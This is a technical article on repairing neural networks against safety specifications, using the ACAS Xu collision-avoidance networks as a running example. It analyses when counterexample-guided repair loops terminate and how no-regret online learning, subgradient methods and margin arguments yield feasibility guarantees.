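# No-regret online learning for training neural networks against counterexamples

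## Network repair as a problem with infinitely many constraints

Neural network repair means changing a trained network that violates a safety requirement so that it meets the requirement while still performing its original task well. The requirement usually covers a whole region of inputs, such as every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead at close range, so no finite number of tests can prove that the network meets it. Repair therefore draws on formal verification, which supplies programs that either prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it, and on robust optimisation, the mathematics of choosing a solution that satisfies a constraint in every possible case. Some methods also draw on online learning, the study of making repeated decisions when the losses are not known in advance.

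### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test a verification program called Reluplex. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the aircraft receives the advisory with the lowest score.

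One requirement covers head-on approaches, where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both fly at more than about 960 feet per second. The network must never advise "clear of conflict" for any input in this box. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they checked meet this requirement. They considered an earlier test of the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters insufficient for such a claim, because a continuous function can give a wrong output between any two test points.

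A second requirement is that when the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five advisories. Of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, 35 violated it. Engineers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The requirement still became a test case for repair methods, which enforce any requirement their users specify, even one the users would waive on reflection. Boetius, Leue and Sutter repaired 34 networks that violated this requirement in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023).

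### Specifications, violations and verifiers

A specification is a set X of inputs together with the set of outputs the network may give on them. Boetius and colleagues express this condition as a number using a satisfaction function, which is zero or positive exactly when the output is allowed. Its negative is the violation g(θ, x), where θ is the network's parameters and x is an input. Both sign conventions appear in the literature. When g is positive, the network violates the specification at x, and repair changes θ to reduce g.

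For the head-on requirement, g(θ, x) is the lowest score among the four turning advisories minus the score of "clear of conflict". If "clear of conflict" scores 0.2 and the best turn scores 0.5, the violation is 0.3 and the network gives the forbidden advice. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.9, the violation is −0.4 and the network is safe at that input with room to spare. (The satisfaction function that Boetius and colleagues print for the distant-intruder rule takes a maximum over all five scores, "clear of conflict" included. Read literally, every network would pass. The maximum has to run over the other four.)

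An input in X with positive violation is a counterexample. A verifier is a procedure that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the network satisfies the specification. An optimal verifier returns the input in X with the largest violation, while an early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. A falsifier also searches for counterexamples, often by gradient ascent on the violation from random starting points, but it can miss them, so finding none does not prove that the network satisfies the specification.

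Verification is computationally demanding. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, the standard type in this literature, whose units compute max(0, z). Current tools rely on bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that encloses the function of interest between linear bounds over a box, checks whether the bounds settle the question, and splits the box into smaller ones where they do not. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Because it can return "unknown", a practical verifier with a time limit does not meet the definition above. The same program can also run as a global optimiser with certified bounds, which brings it close to an optimal verifier.

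Repair is then the following problem:

minimise J(θ) over all parameters θ, subject to g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

J measures lost performance, for example the ordinary training loss or the distance from the original parameters. A box contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. One can combine them into the single constraint that the maximum of g(θ, x) over X is at most zero, but evaluating that constraint once takes a full run of an optimal verifier.

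### The ordinary repair loop

The usual way to handle infinitely many constraints is to work with a few and add more as they turn out to matter. Counterexample-guided repair does this as follows.

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples and a network that minimises J.
2. Run the verifier on the current network. If no input in X has positive violation, stop.
3. Otherwise add the returned counterexample to the list.
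4. Retrain: find parameters that minimise J subject to g(θ, x) ≤ 0 at every input on the list. Return to step 2.

If the loop stops, the last network is optimal. It satisfies every constraint, because the verifier found no violation. It also minimises J under only some of the constraints, so no network that satisfies all of them can have a lower J. If retraining finds only a local minimum, the network is only locally optimal. Boetius and colleagues asked whether the loop always stops, assuming that each retraining step succeeds.

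The loop does stop for simple models with an optimal verifier. Suppose the violation is linear in the input and X is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and finitely many corners. Linear regression models and linear support vector machines with linear specifications are examples. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so every worst counterexample is a corner. Since there are finitely many corners, the verifier eventually returns one that is already on the list. The current network satisfies the constraint there, so its largest violation is at most zero and the loop stops.

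The counting argument also applies to a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron over a box, provided the verifier returns a corner whenever one is among the worst inputs. The violation is monotone in each input when the others are held fixed. Starting from any worst input, we can therefore move each coordinate in turn to one of its bounds without lowering the violation, so some corner is also a worst input.

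Termination fails once X is unbounded. Boetius and colleagues build their counterexample from a one-parameter network, which in terms of the violation has

g(θ, x) = 1 − max(0, θ − x) − max(0, −θ), with J(θ) = max(0, −θ),

and x may be any real number. Every θ of zero or more has the ideal performance J = 0, so let the loop start at θ = 1. Any x of 1 or more is then a worst input, with violation 1. Say the verifier returns x = 1. Retraining moves to θ = 2, which fixes that input and keeps J at zero. The verifier returns x = 2, retraining moves to θ = 3, and so on for ever. The answer was θ = −1 all along, and the loop runs away from it. This is a constructed case. For the variant in which the input weight is a parameter too, some runs of the loop stop and others do not, and for the standard fully connected version the proof repairs one parameter and freezes the rest.

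The loop can also fail on a bounded set if the verifier may return any counterexample, not just the most violated one. Suppose a model outputs θ − x on the interval from 0 to 1 and its output must never be negative, so that g(θ, x) = x − θ, with J(θ) = |θ|. The solution is θ = 1, and the loop reaches it after one round if an optimal verifier returns x = 1. An early-exit verifier may instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, always a little above the current θ and always below 1/2. Each retraining raises θ only to the latest counterexample. The reported violations shrink to zero while the violation at x = 1 stays above 1/2, so the loop seems to converge if one tracks only the reported counterexamples.

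The remaining case of practical interest is a multi-layer network with a bounded box of inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the repair loop always terminates in this case. The worst input can be anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change, so the argument that counts the box's corners no longer applies. The construction that prevents termination with unbounded inputs doesn't apply either, because counterexamples in a bounded box cannot diverge to infinity. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gives a termination guarantee for a related loop, which repairs abstraction-based neural network controllers and adds constraints only when an analysis of the states they can reach fails. In practice, Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless loops, even with early-exit verifiers.

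Some of the difficulty comes from requiring a violation of exactly zero. Suppose instead that the loop stops once the network is ε-feasible, meaning that it violates the specification by at most ε at every allowed input. Suppose also that, for every network the loop might visit, the violation changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input. The current network has no violation at any listed input, so a new counterexample with violation above ε must be more than ε/L away from all of them. A bounded box can hold only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop. But the bound on the number of counterexamples can be very large. A five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 can hold about ten billion points spaced 0.01 apart, measured by the largest coordinate difference.

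### Online learning from the beginning

In each round t of online learning, a learner chooses a point θ_t from a set K of allowed decisions, then sees a loss function f_t and incurs the loss f_t(θ_t). The loss functions need not follow a pattern, and an opponent may choose them to hurt the learner. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, assumes that K is a bounded set that is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and that each f_t is a convex function, meaning its graph never rises above the chord between any two of its points.

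In such a game the total loss alone is a poor measure of skill, since the opponent can make every choice expensive. Regret compares the learner with the best constant choice in hindsight:

regret after T rounds = f_1(θ_1) + … + f_T(θ_T) − the smallest value of f_1(u) + … + f_T(u) over all fixed u in K.

If regret grows more slowly than T, as √T does, then regret/T goes to zero, and the learner's average loss comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed choice or falls below it. The learner achieves this without knowing the losses in advance, even though the best fixed choice is picked with all of them known. When every round has the same convex loss f, the guarantee also covers the average of the points played. By convexity, the loss at the average point is at most the average of the losses, so it exceeds the minimum of f by at most regret/T.

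Online gradient descent is the simplest learner with such a guarantee. After each round it steps against the gradient of the loss it has just seen, and if the step leaves K it moves to the nearest point of K:

θ_{t+1} = the point of K nearest to θ_t − η ∇f_t(θ_t).

Let D be the diameter of K, G a bound on the length of the gradients, and u the best fixed choice. Moving to the nearest point of K never increases the distance to u, so the squared distance after a step satisfies

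‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η ∇f_t(θ_t)·(θ_t − u) + η²G².

In the sum over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last, and the total of the products ∇f_t(θ_t)·(θ_t − u) is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Because each f_t is convex, f_t(θ_t) − f_t(u) is no larger than the product in round t, so regret has the same bound. With the step size η = D/(G√T), this bound is DG√T. Hazan uses the shrinking step D/(G√t), which does not require knowing T beforehand, and obtains a bound of 1.5·DG√T.

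No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √T in general. If fair coin flips decide the losses, every learner breaks even on average, but the best fixed choice in hindsight gains from the surplus of heads or tails, which is typically about √T.

Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, suits a learner with a finite list of N options. A learner that picks options by a deterministic rule is in trouble here. With two options, an opponent who can predict the choice makes it wrong in all T rounds, while the better option is wrong in at most half of them. So the learner keeps a positive weight W_t(i) on each option, all equal to 1 at the start, and draws option i with probability proportional to its weight. If option i then has loss ℓ_t(i), the update is

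W_{t+1}(i) = W_t(i) · exp(−η ℓ_t(i)).

For losses between 0 and 1, Hazan's analysis bounds the expected regret over T rounds with N options by ηT + (ln N)/η, which is 2√(T ln N) at the best η. The bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm. With a million options and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret per round is at most about 0.074.

Follow-the-leader is a more obvious strategy than either, but it is worse. In round t + 1 it plays the minimiser of f_1 + … + f_t, the point that would have been best so far. Let K be the interval from −1 to 1 and let the losses be as follows.

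| Round | Choice | Loss function revealed | Loss paid | Sum of loss functions so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | θ/2 | 0 | θ/2 |
| 2 | −1 | −θ | 1 | −θ/2 |
| 3 | 1 | θ | 1 | θ/2 |
| 4 | −1 | −θ | 1 | −θ/2 |

The leader keeps flipping from one end of the interval to the other and incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while the constant choice 0 incurs no loss. Regret is therefore at least T − 1, which is linear in T. *Regret Bound by Variation for Online Convex Optimization* (2011) notes that plain follow-the-leader cannot guarantee sublinear regret, and lists several variants designed to fix this.

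One of them, which *An Efficient Interior-Point Method for Online Convex Optimization* (2023) presents as follow-the-regularised-leader, adds a fixed penalty to the sum before minimising it. With the penalty θ²/(2η), the learner in the table moves only between −η/2 and η/2 and loses η/2 per round. With η = 1/√T, its total loss is about √T/2. However, every round still requires solving an optimisation problem over all of K.

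### Repair as follow-the-leader

The repair loop fits this game closely. In each round the learner proposes a network, the verifier returns a counterexample x_t, and the loss is the violation at x_t with negative values set to zero. Clipping prevents a wide safety margin at one input from cancelling a failure at another. A network that satisfies every constraint on the list has a total clipped loss of zero, the minimum possible. So when the retraining step of the ordinary loop succeeds, it returns a leader, which makes the loop follow-the-leader on clipped violations, with J breaking ties among leaders.

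If some network satisfies the whole specification, the best total in hindsight is zero, and the loop's regret is the sum of the violations the verifier reported. In the runaway example, that sum grows by 1 every round, so regret is again linear. In the early-exit example, the reported violations add up to less than 1/2 however long the loop runs, even though the model never becomes safe. Low regret therefore means little unless the verifier returns large violations when they exist.

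Online gradient descent would not fix the runaway example. At x = 1, the violation is flat on one side of θ = 1 and gets smaller on the other, so it is not convex in θ. For any x above 1, the gradient at θ = 1 is zero, so the learner never moves. The regret bounds above assume convex losses, but the violation of a ReLU network is generally not convex in its weights.

Where the bounds apply, a low-regret learner takes a damped step instead of jumping to the current leader, so one new counterexample changes the network only slightly. The hope is that the average violation over T rounds then approaches that of the best single network at a rate of about 1/√T, without the number of rounds needed growing exponentially with the number of inputs.

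## How low regret turns counterexamples into a feasible solution

When the violation is convex in the network's parameters, low regret brings the average violation close to that of the best single network. Let K be a convex set of parameters, and suppose the violation g(θ, x) is convex in θ for every input x. The argument makes no assumption about how g depends on x, so the verifier may have to maximize a function with many local maxima. Let V(θ) be the worst-case violation, the largest value of g(θ, x) over all inputs x in X. V is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Let θ* be the point of K where V is smallest. If some network in K satisfies the specification, V(θ*) is zero or negative.

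In round t the learner proposes θ_t. An optimal verifier returns x_t, the worst input for θ_t, so g(θ_t, x_t) = V(θ_t). The learner then takes a gradient step on the loss f_t(θ) = g(θ, x_t) to get θ_{t+1}. The loss is the unclipped violation. Because x_t is the worst input for θ_t, a wide margin at another input cannot hide a failure.

### The proof

1. The average of V(θ_1), …, V(θ_T) equals [g(θ_1, x_1) + … + g(θ_T, x_T)]/T, because the verifier returned the worst input each time.
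2. By the definition of regret, that equals regret/T plus the smallest value, over all fixed u in K, of [g(u, x_1) + … + g(u, x_T)]/T.
3. The smallest value over u is at most the value at u = θ*, which is [g(θ*, x_1) + … + g(θ*, x_T)]/T.
4. Each x_t is one of the inputs in X, so g(θ*, x_t) ≤ V(θ*) in every round. The average in line 3 is therefore at most V(θ*).

So the average worst-case violation over T rounds is at most V(θ*) + regret/T. This four-line derivation does not use convexity, but the regret bound for online gradient descent, DG√T, holds only for convex losses. With that bound, the average violation exceeds the best achievable value by at most DG/√T. Since the proof compares the learner only with θ*, D can be the distance from the starting point to θ*, which may be much smaller than the diameter of K. With G = 10 and D = 1, the average comes within 0.1 of the best value in at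 most 10,000 rounds. The number of parameters and the size of X affect this figure only through G and D.

The verifier picks x_t after seeing θ_t, which makes it an anticipating adversary. Many regret bounds fail against such adversaries, but gradient descent's bound still holds. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2017) explains that gradient descent is deterministic, so an opponent who knows the past losses can already compute θ_t and gains nothing by seeing it. This argument does not apply to a learner that draws its move at random.

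The verifier does not have to find the worst input either. If it returns an input whose violation is within δ of the worst, line 1 loses at most δ per round and the final bound grows by δ. Using a global optimiser with certified upper and lower bounds as the verifier provides such a δ.

### Choosing one network from the run

The theorem bounds an average over T networks, but a user needs a single network. Since V is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the averaged parameters (θ_1 + … + θ_T)/T have a worst-case violation of at most V(θ*) + regret/T. If the specification is satisfiable within K, the averaged network is ε-feasible once regret/T falls to ε.

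A simpler option is to return the best iterate instead of the averaged network. At least one of V(θ_1), …, V(θ_T) is no larger than their average, so at least one iterate satisfies the bound. The verifier measured V(θ_t) in round t, so the learner can identify the best iterate. Keeping it requires one extra copy of the parameters and no extra verifier calls, whereas finding the averaged network's violation takes another call because the verifier has never examined that network. Averaging also requires V to be convex so that Jensen's inequality applies, while the best iterate's violation is at most the average violation for any V.

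Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, prove both statements together for problems whose constraints must hold for every value of some uncertain data. They started from a method by Mutapcic and Boyd that works like the ordinary repair loop and whose known bound on the number of rounds is exponential in the number of variables. They replaced its full re-solving step with a gradient-type update that needs less computation. In their theorem, the learner's regret per round and the verifier's error add up to at most ε. Any iterate with a small enough reported violation is ε-feasible and ends the search, and if the average reported violation is small enough, the averaged solution is ε-feasible.

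If the average is too large, they conclude that no solution exists. This follows from rearranging the bound above:

V(θ*) ≥ average worst-case violation − regret/T.

The verifier measures the average and the learner can bound its regret, so the user can compute the right-hand side. If it is positive, no network in K satisfies the specification. The ordinary repair loop stops without a solution only when retraining fails, and if the training problem is non-convex, the optimiser may have missed a solution that exists.

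The same certificate lets the user optimize the performance measure J, which has played no part in the game so far. If J is convex, the user can restrict K to parameters with J(θ) ≤ v and run the game again to check whether an ε-feasible network remains. If the run returns a certificate of infeasibility, v was too low. Otherwise, the user can try a lower v. Each run halves the interval of possible values, so the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. Seven runs narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.01.

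Jensen's inequality can fail when the set of allowed inputs depends on the network, as it does when a specification covers the states that a controller can reach. *Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) studies games in which the first player's move restricts the moves open to an opponent who then responds optimally. It states that the first player's average move is within ε of optimal once its average regret is at most ε, which a gradient-type learner achieves in about 1/ε² rounds. The proof relies on a proposition, false in general, that the worst-case violation V is convex whenever the objective and the constraints are convex in the first player's move and concave in the opponent's. For example, suppose θ lies between 0.1 and 1, the allowed inputs x satisfy x² ≤ θ, and the violation is x. All the stated conditions hold, yet V(θ) = √θ,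 which is concave. The networks θ = 0.1 and θ = 1 have worst-case violations of 0.32 and 1, which average 0.66, but the averaged network θ = 0.55 has a worst-case violation of 0.74. The theorem is sound when the set of inputs is fixed, and even when the set changes, the best iterate's violation is no larger than the average violation over rounds.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ that must equal 0. We can write this as two constraints, θ ≤ 0 and −θ ≤ 0, so the worst-case violation is |θ|. The learner starts at θ = 1 and uses a step of 0.4. When θ is positive, the verifier returns the first constraint and the learner lowers θ. When θ is negative, the verifier returns the second and the learner raises θ.

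| Round | θ | Worst-case violation | Average of θ so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Over ten rounds the mean violation is (1 + 0.6 + 8 × 0.2)/10 = 0.32. For a fixed step η, the gradient-descent bound on regret/T is D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. With η = 0.4, D = 1 and G = 1, this is 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.325, so the bound is nearly tight here. The first term, which depends on the distance from the start, shrinks as T grows, while the second depends on the step size and stays fixed. After 100 rounds the mean violation is 0.212 and the bound is 0.2125, and only a smaller step would reduce either much further.

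The last iterate reaches a violation of 0.2 in round 3, and neither it nor the best iterate ever improves on that. The average keeps improving because the learner's overshoots on the two sides cancel, but the poor early rounds raise its violation at first. It matches the best iterate in round 8 and first beats it in round 10, with a violation of 0.16. By round 100 its violation is 0.016, far below its guarantee.

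A slightly different starting point changes the ranking. From θ = 0.81, the iterates are 0.81, 0.41, 0.01, −0.39, 0.01, −0.39 and so on. After ten rounds, the best iterate has a violation of 0.01, the averaged parameter 0.03 and the last iterate 0.39. Someone who stops after round 10 and keeps the current model gets one almost as bad as the model from round 2, although the verifier had already checked a nearly feasible one in round 3.

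The example can also show a certificate of infeasibility. If the constraints are instead θ ≤ −0.5 and θ ≥ 0.5, which contradict each other, and the search covers the interval from −1 to 1, the worst-case violation becomes |θ| + 0.5. The iterates are the same as in the table, and their mean violation over ten rounds is 0.82. No point in the interval is more than 2 away from the start, so regret/T is at most 4/8 + 0.2 = 0.7. Every θ in the interval therefore violates some constraint by at least 0.82 − 0.7 = 0.12. The true minimum violation is 0.5, so this bound is loose, but it is enough to prove that no θ in the interval is feasible.

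### How far the last iterate can be trusted

Practitioners usually keep the last network, so it matters how much worse it can be than the best. Gradient descent against an optimal verifier is the subgradient method, the standard way to minimise a convex function with corners. The loss g(θ, x_t) never exceeds V(θ) and equals it at θ_t, so the gradient of the loss at θ_t is also a subgradient of V there. Known results about the subgradient method therefore apply directly to the repair game.

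Beretta, Cesari and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method* that with a constant step η, the function's value at the last iterate exceeds the best value by at most d·η·L², where d is the number of parameters and L bounds how steep the function is. With one parameter and a step of 0.4, the gap is at most 0.4, and the run that started at 0.81 has a gap of 0.38. If the gap were larger than the bound, there would be more than d earlier iterates whose directions to the last iterate form obtuse angles with one another and all lie on one side of a plane. This is impossible in d dimensions.

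For a network with hundreds of parameters or more, this bound is too weak to be useful, and one that doesn't depend on the dimension is better. Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, compare the last iterate with the guarantee for the best one, which is DG/√(N+1) after N steps. With the usual constant step size, the last iterate's guarantee is worse by a factor of 5/4 + ln(N)/4, about 3.6 after 10,000 steps. With the best constant step size for the last iterate, the factor drops to about 1.8. They also designed a sequence of step sizes that gives the last iterate the same guarantee as the best one, but the user has to fix N in advance.

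That condition is awkward for repair, where the loop should stop when the verifier finds no counterexamples and nobody knows beforehand when that will be. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, prove that if the step schedule is fixed without knowledge of T, the best worst-case rate for the last iterate is √(log T / T) rather than 1/√T. *Convergence Rate of Projected Subgradient Method with Time-varying Step-sizes* (2024) shows that with steps that shrink over time, the averaged iterate reaches the optimal 1/√T rate, even if the average gives slightly more weight to recent points.

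In the convex case, keeping the last network weakens the worst-case guarantee by a modest factor, and keeping the best one avoids even that loss. An early-exit verifier does not report worst-case violations, so the learner cannot tell which network was best. Last-iterate guarantees don't solve this problem, because they require a valid slope for V at each step, and the gradient at an arbitrary counterexample need not be one.

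Work on games seeks a stronger guarantee because both players learn. When two low-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating, but the strategies they actually play may not. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, point out that large families of algorithms, including follow-the-regularised-leader, can cycle or behave chaotically in such games. They give a general conversion that turns the average strategies of one learning procedure into the last strategies of another. Combined with an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which counts the most recent observation twice, the conversion makes the last strategies converge to equilibrium at a rate of (log d)/T, where d is the number of options per player.

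The conversion assumes that each player's payoff is linear in that player's own strategy and linear in the joint strategy of the others. The feedback on an average strategy is then the average of the feedback on the individual strategies, so a player who plays running averages can still work out the feedback on each new strategy. The conversion also assumes that every player follows the procedure. A verifier that always returns the worst input doesn't follow it, and the violation of a neural network is rarely linear in its parameters. Cai and colleagues require a guarantee at every round because a learner could otherwise run any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and play the average in round T. A repair loop can do this if the violation is convex.

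*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers players who choose from finitely many actions and see only a noisy payoff for the pair chosen. If the players also see each other's actions, the strategies they play approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. Fiegel and colleagues had shown earlier that without this information the best possible high-probability rate is t^(−1/4). A repair learner has far more information than players in either setting, since it receives the counterexample itself and can compute the violation and its gradient for any network. These results matter most where averaging networks is impractical and both sides have to learn from experience, but they do not improve on the best-iterate guarantee for a learner facing an optimal verifier.

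### Exact feasibility from a margin

The guarantees so far allow a violation of up to ε. They can be made exact if some solution satisfies the specification with a margin. Suppose K contains a point u with g(u, x) ≤ −γ for every x in X, where γ > 0 is the margin. Suppose also that the starting point lies within D of u and that gradients have length at most G.

As long as the loop continues, the verifier returns a counterexample x_t with g(θ_t, x_t) > 0, while g(u, x_t) ≤ −γ. The learner's loss therefore exceeds that of u by more than γ in every round, so its regret against u exceeds γT after T rounds. Gradient descent can keep this regret below GD√T, in which case γT < GD√T and the loop runs for fewer than (GD/γ)² rounds. The bound depends on using the unclipped loss, because clipping would raise the loss of u to zero and remove the margin.

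One can also prove the bound by following the distance to u, which removes the need to know T when choosing the step. For a convex loss, the earlier inequality for a gradient step becomes

‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η[g(θ_t, x_t) − g(u, x_t)] + η²G².

The bracket is larger than γ, so with the step η = γ/G², every counterexample reduces the squared distance to u by more than γ²/G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot become negative, so there are fewer than (GD/γ)² counterexamples. After the last one, the verifier finds no more, and the current network satisfies the specification exactly.

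For G = 10, D = 1 and γ = 0.5, the step is 0.005, each counterexample reduces the squared distance by more than 0.0025, and the loop stops after fewer than 400 counterexamples. One final verifier call proves that the network is safe. The user needs to know G and γ, but not D or u. Underestimating the margin γ only makes the loop take longer. For example, using half the true margin halves the step and raises the limit from 400 to about 533 counterexamples. If the user overestimates the margin by a factor of two or more, the argument no longer guarantees that the loop stops.

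The proof uses only the fact that x_t is a counterexample, so an early-exit verifier is enough. In the earlier model, the output θ − x must not be negative for x between 0 and 1, and full retraining could stall below θ = 1/2. The point u = 1.5 has a margin of 0.5, gradients have length 1, and θ starts at 0, a distance of 1.5 from u, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 is guaranteed to stop after fewer than nine counterexamples. It needs two, because each step raises θ by 0.5 however small the reported violation, taking θ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, which is safe.

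A fixed step can also overshoot, so the final network may not be the one with the lowest J. If J is the distance from the original parameters, it is still at most 2D, because every step brings the network closer to u and the final network therefore lies within D of u.

The argument gives no bound without a margin. No θ satisfies the requirement θ = 0 with slack, and the loop in the table never stops. If the requirement is |θ| ≤ 0.3 instead, θ = 0 has a margin of 0.3, and the bound is (1/0.3)², or about 11 counterexamples. With a step of 0.3, the iterates are 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the loop stops after three counterexamples.

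The same reasoning underlies the perceptron convergence theorem. A perceptron classifies a vector z as +1 or −1 by the sign of w·z, where w is a vector of weights. It starts with w = 0, and whenever it misclassifies an example z with label y, it adds y·z to the weights. Suppose every example has length at most R and some w of length 1 classifies them all with a margin γ, so that y(w·z) ≥ γ. Then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples there are. In repair terms, the violation is −y(w·z), its gradient has length at most R, and the start is at distance 1 from the solution, so GD/γ becomes R/γ. The perceptron needs no special step size because it starts at zero and its violation has no constant term, so changing the step rescales all the weights without changing which examples it gets wrong. The step size does matter in repair, which starts from a trained network.

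### Repairing only the last layer

Even in a multi-layer network, the violation can be convex in the weights of the last layer. If repair freezes every earlier layer, those layers turn an input x into a feature vector φ(x), and the last layer computes each output score as a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. Each score is then linear in the remaining parameters, apart from a fixed offset. The last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, so with five scores there are 255 parameters to repair.

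In this system, the advice with the lower score is preferred. If a rule requires "strong right" to score below "clear of conflict", its violation is the score of "strong right" minus that of "clear of conflict", which is a linear function of the last layer. If a specification requires several linear inequalities to hold at once, its violation is the largest of several linear functions, which is convex. A rule that the network must always give a particular piece of advice has this form, as does an upper limit on a score.

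If a rule requires at least one of several linear inequalities to hold, its violation is generally not convex, because it is the minimum of several linear functions. The head-on requirement is such a rule, since any of the four turns satisfies it. Suppose "clear of conflict" always scores 0, and two turns score −1 and 3 under one last layer and 3 and −1 under another, with the other two turns scoring higher. Both last layers are safe, but their average gives the first two turns a score of 1 each, so "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and the network gives the forbidden advice.

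Users can avoid this problem by choosing the turn in advance. Requiring "strong right" to beat "clear of conflict" throughout the head-on box is linear, and it is stricter than the original rule, so any network that meets it also satisfies that rule. Users can also require "strong right" in one part of the box and "strong left" in another, because the theory only needs the violation to be convex in the parameters for each input separately. However, a poor choice may exclude every acceptable network or force larger changes than the original rule would.

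When the verifier returns a counterexample x_t, the learner subtracts a small multiple of φ(x_t) from the weights for "strong right", adds the same multiple to the weights for "clear of conflict", and adjusts the two constants in the same way. This is the perceptron update applied to two scores at once. The gradient is √2 times as long as the feature vector, counting the constant as one more feature equal to 1. If verification bounds show that this vector is never longer than 7 on the box, G is below 10. If a last layer within distance 1 of the original satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.5, the loop then finds a verified network after fewer than 400 counterexamples.

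The verifier's task remains hard because it must still search the whole box, and the frozen layers are as non-linear in x as before. It can save some work by reusing its bounds on those layers, which never change. J causes no difficulty because the distance from the original weights is convex, as are the usual training losses once the features are fixed. The user can therefore search for the lowest acceptable J by bisection.

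Freezing the features can make repair impossible. If two inputs in X have the same features, every last layer gives them the same scores, so none can satisfy a specification that requires different advice for them. The average violation then stays high, and once the regret bound is small enough, the certificate of infeasibility proves that changing the last layer alone cannot fix the network. The user then has to change the features by training earlier layers, and the violation is not convex in those layers' weights. More often, a last layer that satisfies the specification exists, but only far from the original, which raises D and may damage the network's ordinary performance.

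## Letting the adversary learn while a training routine responds

In the game above, the learner changes the network in small steps and a verifier finds the worst input for each new network. The roles can also be reversed, so that the adversary updates its choice of input by a low-regret rule and a training oracle responds in each round. Given fixed inputs or a weighting over them, the oracle returns a network that nearly minimises the violation there, which is close to what ordinary training does. This suits neural networks because only the adversary needs a regret bound, so the game itself no longer requires the violation to be convex in the weights.

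### An adversary that follows the gradient

Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues developed this arrangement for convex programs with uncertain data in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014). Requiring the constraints to hold for every possible value of the data often produces a harder type of program, which takes longer to solve. For example, a linear program whose data may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid becomes a quadratic program. Ben-Tal and colleagues asked whether one could instead solve the robust problem by repeatedly calling a solver for the ordinary problem.

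In repair terms, their oracle receives a fixed input x and either returns parameters θ in K with g(θ, x) ≤ ε or correctly reports that no θ in K has g(θ, x) ≤ 0. As before, K is convex and g is convex in θ. The algorithm also requires the adversary's set X to be bounded and convex, and g to be concave in x, meaning that its graph never falls below the chord between any two of its points. D is now the diameter of X, and G bounds the length of the gradient of g with respect to x.

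1. Set T to G²D²/ε², rounded up, and the step η to D/(G√T). Start from any input x_1 in X.
2. Call the oracle on x_t. If it reports that no θ works, stop and declare the specification infeasible. Otherwise it returns θ_t.
3. Move the input uphill: x_{t+1} is the point of X nearest to x_t + η∇_x g(θ_t, x_t).
4. After T rounds, return the average of θ_1, …, θ_T.

With several constraints, each has its own input that moves separately, and the oracle must satisfy all of them at once.

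The oracle ensures that g(θ_t, x_t) ≤ ε in every round, so the average of g(θ_t, x_t) over the rounds is at most ε. Gradient ascent on a concave function is the same as gradient descent on its negative, which is convex, so the regret bound for online gradient descent applies to the adversary. For every fixed x in X, the average of g(θ_t, x) therefore exceeds the average of g(θ_t, x_t) by at most GD/√T, which is at most ε, so the average of g(θ_t, x) is at most 2ε. Since g is convex in θ, the averaged parameters violate the specification by at most 2ε at every x.

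If the oracle proves that no θ works at x_t, the specification is infeasible, because any θ that works for all inputs must also work at x_t. Failing to find a θ by gradient training does not prove that none exists.

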